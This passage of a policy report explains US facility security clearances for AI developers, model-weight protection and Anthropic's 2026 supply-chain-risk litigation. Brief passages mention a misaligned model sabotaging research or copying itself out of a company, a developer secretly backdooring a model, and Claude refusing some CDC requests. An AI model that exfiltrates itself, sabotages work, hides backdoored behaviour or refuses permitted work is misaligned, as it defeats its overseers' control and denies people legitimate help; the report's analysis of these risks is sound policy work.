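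They recommended adding 436 people, including 230 industrial security representatives and 164 computer security specialists. By September 2025, the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security had not adopted this or either of the cheaper options. Its officials told GAO that DCSA's proposal lacked supporting data and a clear link to policy requirements. They were considering a larger role for the military departments and longer intervals between reviews, which would bring DCSA closer to its targets without more inspections.

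All 12 groups also criticised the centre that DCSA created in 2019 to oversee lower-risk companies with no classified material on site. It covers about 5,000 facilities, but in June 2025 it had 11 civilian employees and 47 contractors. Participants complained of slow or standardised replies to companies and poor compliance at the facilities it oversees. DCSA planned to increase the centre's remote reviews from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in 2026, with eight staff on loan from the regions. Alder could come under this centre if its engineers work only at Army sites, unless DCSA decides that its AI work supports a critical programme or technology.

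DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. Most involved classified information appearing on an unclassified system, and contractors themselves reported most of them. By September 2025, DCSA had closed 576, after an average of 67 days, and the remaining 239 had been open for an average of 101 days. These figures leave out violations that companies missed or concealed, so they do not show how many occurred.

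DCSA was also tracking 1,032 open vulnerabilities in September 2025. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to reach classified information. The largest categories were security procedures (22 per cent), training (20 per cent), decisions about employees' access (16 per cent) and reporting (13 per cent). Information system security accounted for 11 per cent, and storage problems fell within the remaining 18 per cent. Storage problems may be relatively uncommon partly because most cleared facilities hold nothing classified.

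According to DCSA, inspectors find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. GAO repeats this estimate without showing the calculation, so the exact multiplier may be unreliable, but participants in 10 focus groups agreed that long gaps make problems more likely. A cleared company may have gone years without an inspection, so its clearance alone is weak evidence that its security is good now.

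The Defense Department agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, which included making a plan to deal with the staff shortage and assessing the centre's performance.

### Termination, invalidation and revocation

A facility clearance has no expiry date. Under § 117.9 in the eCFR, it lasts until DCSA terminates or revokes it, but DCSA can invalidate it while the company fixes a problem.

**Termination** is an administrative step for a company that no longer needs classified access, and it doesn't imply that the company did anything wrong. If Alder finishes the Army job and has no other classified work, DCSA can end the clearance after consulting the contracting agencies concerned. Alder can also request termination, perhaps because it is leaving the defence market.

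**Invalidation** is a temporary restriction. Alder could not bid for or receive new classified contracts, but it could continue its existing classified work if the Army agreed. According to GAO, DCSA uses invalidation when a company's non-compliance or changed circumstances affect its ability to protect classified information. Failing to report a foreign takeover or losing the only cleared person in a required post could lead to invalidation. A startup that gives both security posts to one employee saves money, but it could be in breach as soon as that person resigns.

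DCSA can **revoke** the clearance of a company that cannot or will not protect classified information, or cannot comply with the NISPOM. DCSA may invalidate the clearance first to give the company a chance to improve, but § 117.9 does not require this. After revocation or termination, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs, and debrief its cleared employees.

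For a company with one large customer, that customer's decision may matter as much as DCSA's. If the Army let Alder continue its classified work during an invalidation, the company would lose only new business while it fixed the problem. If the Army refused, Alder would have to stop that work at once.

### What a company can do about a decision

Section 117.9 gives companies no right to appeal a termination, invalidation or revocation, and sets no deadline for DCSA to restore an invalidated clearance. A formal appeals process does exist for disputes over whether a document is classified. Alder should ask DCSA in writing what the company must correct and whether there is a procedure for contesting the decision.

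A company can recover from an invalidation most directly by fixing the fault and asking DCSA to restore the clearance. The Department of Defense's manual for its own officials, *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), has a separate procedure for this, called revalidation.

Alder can sometimes prevent a dispute by asking DCSA to interpret an unclear rule or waive an impractical one. To request a waiver, Alder must explain why compliance is impractical or unreasonable, and propose alternative protection and a time limit. Alder has to follow the original rule until DCSA approves the request.

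Alder can also complain to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office about how DCSA is administering the programme, although the regulation encourages companies to approach DCSA first. Section 117.7, which provides for these complaints, does not give the director power to restore a clearance. If DCSA has already terminated or revoked Alder's clearance, the company will need a new sponsor that currently needs its classified work.

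## Does a facility clearance protect model weights?

A facility clearance gives a developer's commercial models little direct protection because its requirements apply to classified information. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are normally the company's unclassified property. Alder could pass every DCSA review and still have its weights stolen, and the thief could then run the model.

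### What the rules protect

Under § 117.1 in the eCFR, the NISPOM protects classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop. By its definition, information is classified only if the government has designated it so, which excludes ordinary commercial weights, however valuable or dangerous the model is.

Alder couldn't solve the problem by asking the Army to classify its weights, because the government does not own or control them and nobody produced them for it. Section 117.13 also says that information a company creates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information that the government had already given the company access to. Weights trained on public and licensed text do not incorporate any such information.

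Model weights are unlikely to be controlled unclassified information either. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions* excludes from that category information that a company keeps on its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or the company created or held it for one.

The Department of Energy's wider power over nuclear weapons information could create an exception. If a commercial model could explain how to design a warhead, officials might argue that its weights contained Restricted Data. Part 117 doesn't mention model weights, so it has no test for whether a model contains the information it can explain.

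### The commercial copy in Alder's cloud

Suppose Alder trains one model, and three copies of it are in use. The first runs in a commercial cloud, where Alder's banking customers send it questions through an interface. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes this as a common way for developers to sell a model without giving anyone the weights.

Alder and its cloud provider decide which of their staff can access this copy. Part 117 does not require any of those people to be US citizens, hold clearances or pass a background check.

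The law is less clear if Alder's web crawler has collected leaked classified documents and the model has been trained on them. If that training made the weights classified, a single leaked file could be enough to classify a commercial model. The requirement of prior access in § 117.13 suggests that the weights would not be classified, because the government never gave Alder access to the documents. But if the model's output reproduces a leaked Secret report, that output still discloses classified information, whether or not the weights are classified.

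### The copy on a classified network

A cleared cloud provider runs the second copy on a Secret network for the Army. Only the provider's administrators, Army analysts and any Alder engineers with the necessary clearances can reach it.

Analysts may show this copy Secret footage, but that does not change its weights. According to The Decoder, the models on classified networks have been able to read classified data but not learn from it. The weights are therefore the same as those in Alder's commercial cloud, and moving them to a Secret network does not in itself make them classified. The analysts' questions, the model's answers and any saved conversations may well be classified. The network's operator would probably treat any file leaving the network as classified until someone had reviewed it, so Alder might struggle to get this copy back.

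Here the weights benefit from protection that the government designed for its own secrets, but only inside the network. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, warned in its study of model weight security that thieves can still steal the weights if less secure copies exist elsewhere. Someone who wants Alder's model can target the identical copy in a commercial cloud instead of the Army's network.

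The Defense Department must also have a cybersecurity policy for the AI systems it uses. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of Congress's annual defence authorisation act, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop one.

### The copy trained on classified data

The Army trains the third copy further on Secret footage and analysts' reports. The Defense Department has discussed training commercial models this way. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the training would take place in a secure data centre approved for classified projects. The department would remain the sole owner of the data, and company staff would see classified information only in rare cases and with the right clearance.

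Whether the resulting weights are classified is unsettled. The best argument that they are comes from the definition of derivative classification, which includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. If the model can reproduce the contents of a Secret guide, its weights hold the guide in a new form, much as a translation would. Part 117 also defines information as any knowledge that can be communicated, whatever its physical form. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI* asserts that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification", but this is a contractor's opinion with no legal force.

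That blanket rule is hard to defend, because weights trained on a secret don't necessarily reveal it. A model might learn from Secret footage to tell tractors from missile launchers without retaining where the drone flew or how good its camera was. But that ability could itself be sensitive if it showed which launchers the Army can recognise. Nobody can yet go through a model's billions of weights and mark the classified ones, as an engineer would mark the paragraphs of a report.

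Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that warrants protection. Even a model trained entirely on the Army's unclassified records could conceivably meet that test.

In practice, the Army would decide how to classify the weights, because Section 117.13 gives the contracting agency the final say on classifying information under its contract. Alder should therefore ask the Army to cover the weights in the contract's security specification before training starts. If the specification left them out, the cautious course would be to protect them at the highest classification level in the training data until the Army answered.

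If the weights are classified, the usual rules on clearances and need to know apply to anyone with access to them, and perhaps also to people who only ask the model questions. Part 117 defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", which could include questioning a model that might reveal such information. Engadget reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, has a similar concern that a model shared by the whole department could expose information to staff without the right clearance. The Army could reduce this risk by training separate models for groups with different access.

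Ownership is a separate question. The department's reported plan covers who owns the data, but the trained weights would combine that data with Alder's original model. *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, the trade site OrangeSlices AI's account of a panel discussion, argues that current frameworks are poorly suited to settling who controls a model built from several parties' contributions. Even if the contract gave Alder ownership, Alder could not use classified weights to serve its bank customers. Its engineers also could not build anything classified they learned on the Army job into the commercial model.

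### Protection that may reach the rest of the company

A clearance can still improve the security of the commercial copy indirectly. Its duties vary in how far they extend beyond classified work.

**The duty to report espionage** extends furthest. Under § 117.8, Alder must tell the FBI about possible espionage at "any of its locations." The rule isn't limited to cleared employees or classified systems, and under a later paragraph these reports can include some activities on unclassified systems. If Alder suspected that a foreign intelligence service had recruited an uncleared researcher to copy the commercial weights, it would probably have to report this. The duty might not cover theft by an ordinary criminal who wanted to sell the weights.

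**Reports of suspicious contacts** are narrower. They cover approaches to cleared employees and attempts to get into the cleared facility. If a stranger questioned an uncleared researcher about Alder's training methods, this rule would not require a report, although Alder might have to tell the FBI if it suspected espionage.

**Personnel clearances** help protect the weights only when the people who can access them also do classified work. Suppose 50 employees have direct access to Alder's weights and ten of them work on the Army job. The government has investigated those ten and can keep checking official records about them. The other 40 have passed only the checks that Alder chose to run. Alder cannot request clearances for all 40, because § 117.10 limits requests to the minimum number needed for its classified work and forbids building "a cache of cleared employees".

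**The insider threat programme** also applies only to cleared people, but it covers more of their activity. Part 117 defines an insider as a cleared person with authorised access to any government or contractor resource, including the company's own networks. If a cleared engineer copied the commercial weights without permission, the programme should detect it, because the theft would raise doubts about whether the engineer could be trusted with classified information. The rules do not require the programme to monitor for the same theft by an uncleared engineer.

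Alder could extend the programme to everyone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that insider threat standards for classified work can also be effective for other information. But the paper leaves open whether intensive monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, including California, where Alder has its office.

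Threat information may be the most useful benefit, and the hardest to share. Alder's chief executive might learn from a classified report that a particular foreign group was targeting AI companies. The chief executive could then order tighter controls on the weights, but could not tell an uncleared head of cloud security the classified reason. Need to know is another obstacle, because Part 117 ties it to work essential to a classified contract or programme. A warning about drone footage would fit that definition better than a warning about Alder's commercial model, which an agency might need another basis to share.

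The review of foreign ownership examines the whole company. An electronic communications plan that separated Alder's network from a foreign investor's could also protect the commercial files on Alder's network. But DCSA would judge the plan by how well it protected classified information, so it might accept one that left the model weights on a network the investor could still reach.

### Comparison with advice on securing weights

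RAND's study sets out five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The table compares some of the study's recommendations with the NISPOM.

| Safeguard | Recommendation for weights | NISPOM requirement |
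|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Level 3: check all employees, and screen those with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months | The government investigates the required managers and people who need classified access |
| Access to weights | Level 3: no more than 20 people can make copies | No limit unless the weights are classified |
| Insider threats | Level 3: a programme covering the whole company | A programme covering cleared staff |
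| Testing | Level 3: an elite outside team tries to break in, with access to designs and code | DCSA reviews the protection of classified information |
| Investors | Level 4: vet investors and others with influence | DCSA reviews foreign ownership, control or influence |
| Storage | Level 4: keep weights physically separate and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave | Approved storage and computer systems for classified information |
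| Overall standard | Level 5: protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI | That protection applies only to information in those categories |

Facility clearance requirements come closest to RAND's recommendations on investors, although DCSA's review concentrates on foreign ties and RAND's recommendation covers all investors. The biggest gap is in controls on the weights themselves. At Level 4, for example, RAND suggests that hardware should limit the data leaving each year to a small share of the weights' total size, perhaps 5 per cent. The NISPOM contains nothing similar for an unclassified commercial model.

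A Top Secret facility clearance does not put a developer at Level 5, although the last row of the table could mislead a customer into thinking so. Alder could hold that clearance even if its staff read Top Secret documents only at an Army site and its weights stayed in an ordinary cloud. RAND also lists many Level 5 measures beyond Top Secret protection, including eight independent layers of security. It judged Level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies.

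RAND based its levels on published work and interviews with 32 experts. It meant them as a guide to how much protection a set of measures is likely to give, not as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The table therefore shows what the NISPOM leaves out more reliably than it shows how much risk each omission creates.

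Thiergart and colleagues have since written a preliminary draft of detailed requirements for Level 5. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI developers, and it aims to make Level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, the weights would be kept in isolated enclaves, inside rooms built to an adapted version of the standard for SCIFs. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter those rooms without an escort, and at least two would have to be present at all times.

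The draft adapts rules for classified information by replacing "Classified Information" with "SL5-protected information", a category that includes model weights. The government's powers are harder to carry over. The company's own security chief would approve the rooms, and the draft leaves open whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. It acknowledges that private vetting has inherent limits and suggests that companies may need "classified contract pathways" or new legal authority. A classified contract alone would not be enough, because of the NISPOM's limit on clearance requests.

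Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Most of their defences against foreign states would also help against this threat, but their draft has no measures designed specifically for it. The NISPOM's definition of an insider does not include AI models.

Securing the weights would still leave a developer's research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for the techniques that make models better. Unlike weights, these techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. The NISPOM's briefings and nondisclosure agreements suit that kind of knowledge, but they too cover only classified information.

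Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to bring American AI systems up to RAND's highest security level. Such an effort could close some of these gaps. Congress has taken a more limited step through Defense Department contracts.

### Contract rules that would cover weights

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to create a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make its contractors follow it. The law expressly covers model weights, source code and details of the methods used to develop a system. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, whether or not they see classified information. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks.

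The framework suits weights better than a facility clearance does, but it may take years to arrive. The law requires the department to consider whether the rules would slow AI development too much, and to tailor them to each contractor's tasks. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. The department must build on its existing cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, which took from the 2020 defence authorisation act until autumn 2025 to finalise.

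It is also unclear whether the rules will apply to the copy in Alder's commercial cloud. If the Army has bought the same model, that copy contains the weights of a system the department acquired, so the definition seems to cover it. But the department could decide that tailoring the rules means protecting only the copies it uses.

The law does not cover models that the department has not acquired, which could include the ones most worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. If Alder kept such a model for its own use and trained it without classified data, neither Section 1513 nor the NISPOM would require the company to protect the weights.

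## How have AI developers been cleared?

Anthropic's facility clearance is the best documented of any frontier AI developer's, because the company sued the Defense Department in 2026 and its dealings with the government became part of the court record. The public evidence about other developers is mostly job advertisements and contract announcements.

### Anthropic's route to a Top Secret clearance

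In 2024 Anthropic advertised for a facility security officer and linked the job to testing its models with government agencies. That year it also worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret setting, which it says no other frontier developer had done before. In November 2024 intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through a partnership with the data analysis company Palantir. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Claude Gov is less likely than ordinary Claude models to refuse to work with classified documents.

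DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that DCSA also granted Top Secret personnel clearances.

The court's order helps narrow down the clearance's date and sponsor, though it states neither. Judge Rita Lin lists the clearance among events before 27 February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by August 2024. She also writes that DCSA granted the clearance while Claude Gov's usage restrictions were in place. If she meant the period since the department began using Claude Gov, the clearance came in March 2025 or later, and the vetting began no earlier than September 2023.

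The sponsor was probably a Defense Department body, another agency that relies on DCSA, or a cleared contractor working for one of them. The Department of Energy is a less likely sponsor, despite its early work with Anthropic, because it makes its own eligibility decisions. A contractor preparing to offer Claude to its government customers would fit the dates.

Eighteen months is almost twice the nine and a half months that a startup's first Top Secret clearance would take at average processing times. Judge Lin does not explain the delay, but a review of foreign investment is one possible cause. Anthropic told the appeals court that Google and Amazon Web Services were the only publicly held companies that owned 10 per cent or more of its stock. Both are American, but that disclosure leaves out state-owned funds and any stake between 5 and 10 per cent, which Standard Form 328 would cover.

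In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic its largest defence contract, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling. DCSA had begun vetting Anthropic at least 11 months before the award, so the agreement can't have been the original reason for sponsoring the company.

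### What the clearance allowed Anthropic to do

Anthropic did not need a clearance just to have its model used on a classified network. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Defense Department or to a prime contractor. The department and outside cloud providers then test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

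Once Claude Gov is in use, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what users type. A monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which is only a promise in a contract.

The product approvals didn't require Anthropic to have a clearance either. In June 2025 the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorised Claude at FedRAMP's High level and at Impact Levels 4 and 5. These levels cover only unclassified information.

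The clearance matters when Anthropic's own staff need to understand classified work. Under the July 2025 agreement, for example, they were to help the department find uses for AI and eventually design a prototype, and some of that work could require access to secret material. According to AIChief, a technology news site, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that he knew of no other AI company where cleared staff had done the development work themselves. He was speaking for a company in litigation, and he could hardly know the clearance status of every rival's engineers.

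If the clearance came in March 2025 or later, agencies had been using Claude for at least four months when DCSA cleared its developer.

### How Anthropic lost its defence business

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address kinds of surveillance that AI had made possible.

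On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

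Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. The department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Anthropic, the department also cancelled the $200 million agreement, but the government later argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

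The department used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the designation covers | Defense Department purchases for national security systems | A wider range of the department's technology purchases |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
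| Further proceedings | The government appealed against an earlier injunction, and the appeals court paused that case | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

### The government's arguments about trust

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei, argued that AI models are very vulnerable to manipulation, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's limits.

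He also wrote that Anthropic had become harder to trust because it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions and had grown increasingly hostile in the press. In later declarations, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

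In the litigation, Anthropic responded to the concern about a remote shutdown with evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. By the summer, the department was instead arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it.

That is a more serious concern, because testers cannot yet rule out hidden behaviour by examining a model's weights. But it applies to every developer of large language models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The department also tests each new version and decides when to install it. Judge Lin concluded that the government's only remaining claim specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company.

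The government also relied on an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the refusals malicious or even negligent.

The government also argued that Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk. Ramasamy replied that Anthropic's personnel undergo government security clearance vetting, AIChief reports. This is a good answer for staff who do classified work, but Anthropic can't request clearances for everyone, so the department would learn little from the vetting about an uncleared foreign researcher who helped train the underlying model. However, the NISPOM does not require a cleared company to employ only Americans, and other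 AI developers also rely on foreign researchers. By the time of the summary judgment briefs, the government no longer presented foreign staff as a risk that set Anthropic apart.

### The ruling in California

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She heard both sides again on 30 July and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Parloff (2026) reported the July hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

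The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, violating the First Amendment. The government said it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. She rejected this partly because the government had given Anthropic high levels of security clearance and consistently praised it for two years, while the company kept its usage restrictions. She also found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the disagreement became public.

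Other government actions undermined the government's case. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started to deploy the model.

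Judge Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. A short exchange could have corrected the department's mistaken belief that Anthropic controlled deployed models. She read § 3252 as a law about covert sabotage by an adversary, and a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also broken its own procedures, because it gave no sign of having considered less drastic measures.

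Her ruling does not oblige the department to use Claude. Both sides agreed throughout that it could choose another supplier.

### The ruling in Washington and the appeals

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

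ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the final ruling also favored the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, treated balancing risks from new technology as part of the Secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

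The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar words, both referring to sabotage and to maliciously introducing an unwanted function, so the difference in wording explains little of the courts' disagreement. The courts seem to have differed more over how far a judge should defer to the Secretary's prediction about what Anthropic might do.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might trigger a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable. Any software supplier that negotiates limits on how its product is used could now wonder whether the department will treat those limits as a security threat.

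On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

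In California, the government had appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, Anthropic's position is much as MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, described it in April. The company cannot work on Defense Department contracts but can work with other agencies. Defense contractors may use Claude, but not in their work for the department.

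### A clearance as evidence of trust

Anthropic's lawyers have relied heavily on the clearance, arguing in the company's March lawsuit that the government could not have issued it if officials had found a supply chain risk. The clearance is good evidence that DCSA had no such concern when it made its decision, but it doesn't rule out a later change.

DCSA and Michael were also judging different things. DCSA's review of a company does not cover whether its model contains hidden behaviour or whether the company will accept every contract term the military wants. The department could in principle trust Anthropic's engineers with Top Secret documents and still worry about the next version of Claude. Judge Lin objected that the department had no evidence for that worry and had acted for another reason.

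A developer's clearance means that the government was willing to let the company handle classified information. Customers can therefore infer little from it about whether the company's models are safe to rely on in a military operation.

### A clearance as protection against exclusion

The Defense Department excluded Anthropic despite its clearance. Hegseth used procurement law, so he did not have to withdraw the clearance first or show that Anthropic had mishandled classified information.

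The people who knew most about Anthropic's vetting may not have had a say in its risk assessment. Under the department's rules for § 3252, the assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, whose office oversees DCSA, but Michael wrote it instead. He said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganisation, but Judge Lin found that nobody had changed the regulation to allow this.

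Anthropic also kept its clearance after the designation, at least at first. When it sued, it said that its facility clearance and its employees' personnel clearances remained in place. Judge Lin's August order says the facility clearance was granted and does not mention a withdrawal. An exclusion could still put the clearance at risk later if it left Anthropic without classified work, although work for another department could prevent that. DCSA could also reconsider whether Anthropic poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

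The financial damage from an exclusion can be much greater than the value of the cancelled contract. Anthropic estimated that if all the government's measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department would fall by 50 to 100 per cent. It put the total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had an incentive to overstate its forecasts, but the government did not submit evidence against them.

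A Top Secret clearance would give Alder no better protection if it refused a contract term. Its lawyers could cite the clearance as evidence that the government had once trusted the company, as Anthropic's lawyers did, but only after the department had excluded Alder.

### OpenAI, Google, xAI and Reflection AI

It is much harder to establish whether other frontier developers hold clearances. The public cannot check the government's database, and companies are not allowed to use a clearance for promotion, so their silence is weak evidence that they lack one.

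There is more evidence about OpenAI than about other developers. It has advertised industrial security jobs, which suggests that it runs or is preparing a security programme for classified work, but such advertisements don't prove that a company already holds a clearance. Anthropic advertised for its security officer in 2024 and probably received its clearance no earlier than 2025.

OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department, announced in late February 2026, is better evidence because it involves cleared OpenAI staff. If those employees see classified information in their work for the company, then OpenAI, or the part of it that employs them, needs a facility clearance. The evidence is still indirect, because they may not use their clearances in this job or may have individual access outside the NISP.

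Cleared staff could give OpenAI a view of how its model behaves in classified use, which Anthropic lacked. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a direct rival on the day his own company lost its defence business. But his criticism had some merit, because cleared employees can report a problem without having the power to stop it. Their powers depend on the contract.

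**Google** sells cloud services to the government through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. If that subsidiary holds a facility clearance, its cleared staff could run Google's models on a classified network. The researchers who train those models work in another part of the group, and the subsidiary's clearance would not entitle them to see anything classified.

**xAI** now belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the military and intelligence agencies. SpaceX's experience of classified work could make it easier for xAI to find a sponsor and a security officer. But DCSA clears legal entities, so SpaceX's clearance does not automatically extend to xAI. If xAI remains a separate subsidiary, it needs its own clearance before its employees can do classified work for it. If SpaceX has absorbed xAI as a division, xAI's cleared staff could work under SpaceX's clearance.

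**Reflection AI** is a startup that develops models with downloadable weights. Its agreement with the Defense Department, one of a group the department made in May 2026, doesn't show whether it has a clearance. Such a company needs a clearance less than most, because a cleared contractor can download the model and run it without the developer's help.

### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

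In May 2026 the Defense Department made agreements with several companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Reflection AI, to put their AI on its classified networks. These agreements determine which products the department may use, so a company that signed one does not necessarily hold a facility clearance, which would allow it to receive classified information.

If the department makes such an agreement with Alder, there are several ways to carry it out, with different consequences for Alder's staff.

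| Arrangement | Does Alder need a facility clearance? |
|---|---|
| Alder hands over the weights and unclassified instructions, and government staff run the model | No |
| A cleared cloud provider installs and runs the model as Alder's customer | No, if Alder's staff never need to see classified information |
| Alder is the prime contractor and a cleared subcontractor does all the classified work | Yes, at the subcontractor's level or higher |
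| Alder's engineers investigate faults using classified prompts and answers | Yes, and the engineers need personnel clearances |
| Alder runs the service itself on a classified network | Yes, and the service needs its own authorisation |

The date of an agreement does not prove that a company was cleared by then either, because the department can sign first and sponsor the company afterwards. A developer could appear in a May announcement and then wait many months for its clearance.

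A clearance also does not guarantee a place on the networks. Anthropic is the only developer whose Top Secret facility clearance a court has documented, but it could not take part in these agreements because the department's designation of it under § 4713 was in force at the time.

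## Can a startup be cleared before it wins classified work?

DCSA can clear a startup before it wins a major classified contract if a government body first gives the startup a smaller agreement that requires classified access. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Department office that buys commercial technology for the military, plans to offer such agreements. DIU would sponsor companies that have a promising product but no classified work, and DCSA would decide whether to clear them.

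### The Bridge Program

The clearance plan is part of DIU's Bridge Program, which DIU director Owen West launched in a memo dated 17 August 2026. According to MeriTalk, the programme addresses three obstacles between a successful prototype and military use: classified infrastructure, cybersecurity approvals and testing. West promised that within a year DIU would open shared classified facilities nationwide and halve the time needed to authorise new technology on military networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU tries to transition tech to the frontlines faster*. DIU has already contracted for commercially owned sites in at least nine states, including California, Texas and Massachusetts.

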